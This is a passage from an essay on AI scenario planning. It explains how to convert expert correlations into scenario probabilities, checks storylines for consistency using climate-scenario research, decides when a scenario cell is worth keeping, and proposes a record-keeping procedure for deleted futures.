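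This doesn't remove the need to ask about cells, since a correlation can miss some kinds of dependence. But for two yes-or-no axes the department can convert one answer into the other. Independent axes would give the crowded sprint a probability of 0.20. With the experts' overall odds on each axis, a correlation of r lowers this by r × √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4), so

P(crowded sprint) = 0.20 − 0.245r.

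The experts' figure of 0.10 for the crowded sprint implies a correlation of about 0.41. Treating that cell as nearly impossible, with a probability below 0.01, would require a very strong correlation, above 0.77. The highest value possible with these odds is 0.82.

The department has to specify which correlation it wants. An expert who thinks of pace and concentration as matters of degree, with bell-shaped uncertainty, would need to answer about 0.6 to express the same belief as the 0.41 figure. Someone who compared the two numbers directly might wrongly see a disagreement.

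Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that averaging correlation estimates from several experts, or from several methods, can make them more accurate, though each additional expert or method helps less. The department could ask a handful of experts both questions, about the correlation and about the cells, and average the resulting probabilities. It should also keep the individual answers, because an average doesn't show how much the experts disagree.

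It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI. Researchers can measure accuracy only where they know the right answer, and nobody yet knows how pace and concentration will turn out in 2030. Nobody has experience of a fast take-off either. Clemen and Reilly (1999), who built probability models from correlations supplied by experts, acknowledged that judging these correlations reliably may seem very difficult. An expert with a good record of estimating single quantities may be poor at judging how they move together, so the department can't simply defer to its best forecasters.

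### A check on the climate storylines

Climate research offers a test of what happens when experts combine outcomes informally. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, published emissions scenarios built around four main storylines. People often draw the storylines as a two-by-two matrix, with economic or environmental priorities on one axis and a global or regional outlook on the other.

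In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) used cross-impact balances to check the storylines and rank a very large number of combinations by internal consistency.

They found that the four storylines varied widely in consistency, although researchers had used them side by side for years. They also found that the set underrepresented futures with highly carbon-intensive development.

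The second problem is probably more serious, because a planner who never sees a carbon-heavy future has no reason to prepare for it. Studying a poorly supported storyline wastes some time, but the planner may notice that its parts don't fit. Informal judgement had produced four distinct and memorable stories without revealing what was missing.

The check is limited because its scores are also judgements. Ross, who works with the same method, warns against "mistaking elicitation for identification", here treating expert opinions as if they were measured causes. A low consistency score is a reason to re-examine a storyline, but on its own it is a weak reason to delete one. The method is safer for finding candidates that a team overlooked. Song, Zhang and Lu apply it to a different set of scenarios, for reaching carbon neutrality, in *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal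 Consistency*.

A similar check on the British AI scenarios would need scores for the 13 links in the office's notes and for the two pairs that have no link. It might well rank an open, fast-moving world below Take-Off, and it would show by how much and which scores caused the difference.

### How sure is sure enough?

How strong a judged dependence has to be depends on what the department would lose by being wrong. Suppose it costs £50,000 in staff time to write one more story and test policies against it. Suppose too that the work has a one-in-ten chance of turning up a cheap precaution, which would save £100 million if that future arrived. If the cell has probability p, the expected saving is

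p × 0.1 × £100 million = p × £10 million.

The story is worth its cost if p is above 0.005. The crowded sprint, at 0.10, clears that easily.

Now suppose the department believes that fast progress strictly requires concentration, so that the crowded sprint is impossible. It still has to allow for being wrong, in which case suppose the axes are independent and the cell has a probability of 0.20. If the department's confidence in the strict rule is s, the cell's overall probability is (1 − s) × 0.20, which is below 0.005 only if s is above 97.5%. A department that is 90% sure the cell is impossible should still write the story, because the cell's overall probability is 0.02.

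The standard for deleting a cell falls quickly when less is at stake. If the precaution would save only £1 million, the story pays for itself only when p is above 0.5, and the department can drop it without settling how strong the dependence is. The figures are invented, but they show why two departments could share the same beliefs about AI and reasonably keep different cells. They also leave out the possibility that an unlikely cell takes the place of a better one in a workshop with time for only four stories.

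Few judgements about AI deserve 97.5% confidence. The centre changed its mind about two couplings within months, and the British office attached caveats to most of its own. When a future is high-stakes, a team can therefore delete its cell because of dependence alone mainly if the definitions make that cell contradictory.

### A record for each deleted cell

These cases suggest a short procedure for any team that removes a cell:

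1. Record the step that removed it, the reason and the date.
2. Label it impossible, unlikely or unhelpful.
3. Write the best case for it.
4. Name an observation that would restore it.

The record has to cover every step that removes futures. For the centre, those steps include grouping and story-writing as well as the four rules, and for the office they include the 2026 merger. A written reason for each step would have prompted readers to ask whether it applied to every future removed. The office's reason for its merger, for example, applied to misalignment but not to access.

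The label determines how a cell can come back. An impossible cell contradicts the team's definitions, so no event can restore it, though a change of definition can. An unlikely cell should return when the evidence changes. An unhelpful one duplicates another story or has no bearing on the decision, and it should return when somebody brings a different decision. Applied to futures from the British and European sets and to the department's own matrix, the labels might look like this:

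| Missing future | What removed it | Label | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American front-runner with a narrow lead over China | The centre's front-runner rule | Impossible | A new definition of "front-runner" or "narrow" |
| Powerful open models without large-scale misuse | The centre's open-weights rule, as its text describes it | Unhelpful | A decision about whether to fund open models |
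| A US–China race before AI automates research | The centre's arms-race rule | Unlikely | Both governments commit more than $10 billion to a race while people still do most AI research |
| Advanced AI that anyone can obtain | The office's 2026 merger | Unhelpful | A decision about who may run advanced models |
| Crowded sprint | The department, if it deletes the cell | Unlikely | A sixth developer comes within one doubling time of the leader |

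Without the labels, a later reader may think experts ruled out all five futures, including the second, which the centre didn't consider unlikely.

**The best case** for a deleted cell works against people's tendency to look for support for a judgement they have already reached. A team that has just deleted a cell has little reason to think of ways it might happen. Schweizer used a similar technique in an earlier study of American electricity demand in 2050, asking for reasons and for information that could disprove a judgement. Someone who didn't propose the deletion should write the case. A paragraph is enough, as long as it describes a mechanism and cites whatever evidence exists.

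The British set's merger removed a scenario in which AI is advanced but little used. That scenario might most plausibly arise if, by 2030, AI outperformed experts at most tasks but computing was scarce and developers kept their best systems for research. Employers wouldn't be able to tell who was liable when an agent made a mistake, and public opposition would keep AI out of hospitals, schools and courts. Some evidence of a similar gap already exists. The office reports that only about one in four British firms uses AI as of 2026, and that fewer than a third of employees in those firms use it. If all firms were the same size, fewer than one employee in twelve would be using AI through work, even though AI outperforms experts in some fields.

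The author should also write down the case's weak point. Consumers have taken up AI much faster than firms (ChatGPT alone had around 800 million weekly users by late 2025), and employees may be using it without their employers' knowledge. The story is therefore more believable for formal business use than for use in general, and the department could keep it in that narrower form.

**The observation** should be something that could happen well before the future itself, or it will come too late to be useful. The release of DeepSeek's model was a good sign of this kind because it was much easier to explain if followers could keep up, even though it didn't amount to a dispersed take-off. For the future in which AI is little used, a suitable sign would be a year in which the share of firms using AI hardly rises while capability keeps doubling.

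A team can estimate in advance how much a sign should raise the probability of a deleted cell. Suppose the department deletes the crowded sprint at a probability of 0.02, and a sixth developer catching up is ten times as likely if the world is heading for a crowded sprint as it is otherwise. Seeing a sixth developer catch up would raise the odds from 2:98 to 20:98, a probability of about 0.17, and the cell should then return. If the sign were only twice as likely, the probability would rise to just 0.04, and the department should look for a better sign.

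Somebody also has to watch for the sign. The British office developed its first scenarios in 2023 and published the next edition in June 2026, so a deletion could go unreviewed for more than two years. Its account of the first edition doesn't list the 19 combinations that the team eliminated before the experts voted, so outsiders can't check whether later developments, such as the arrival of cheap and capable Chinese models, should have restored any of them.
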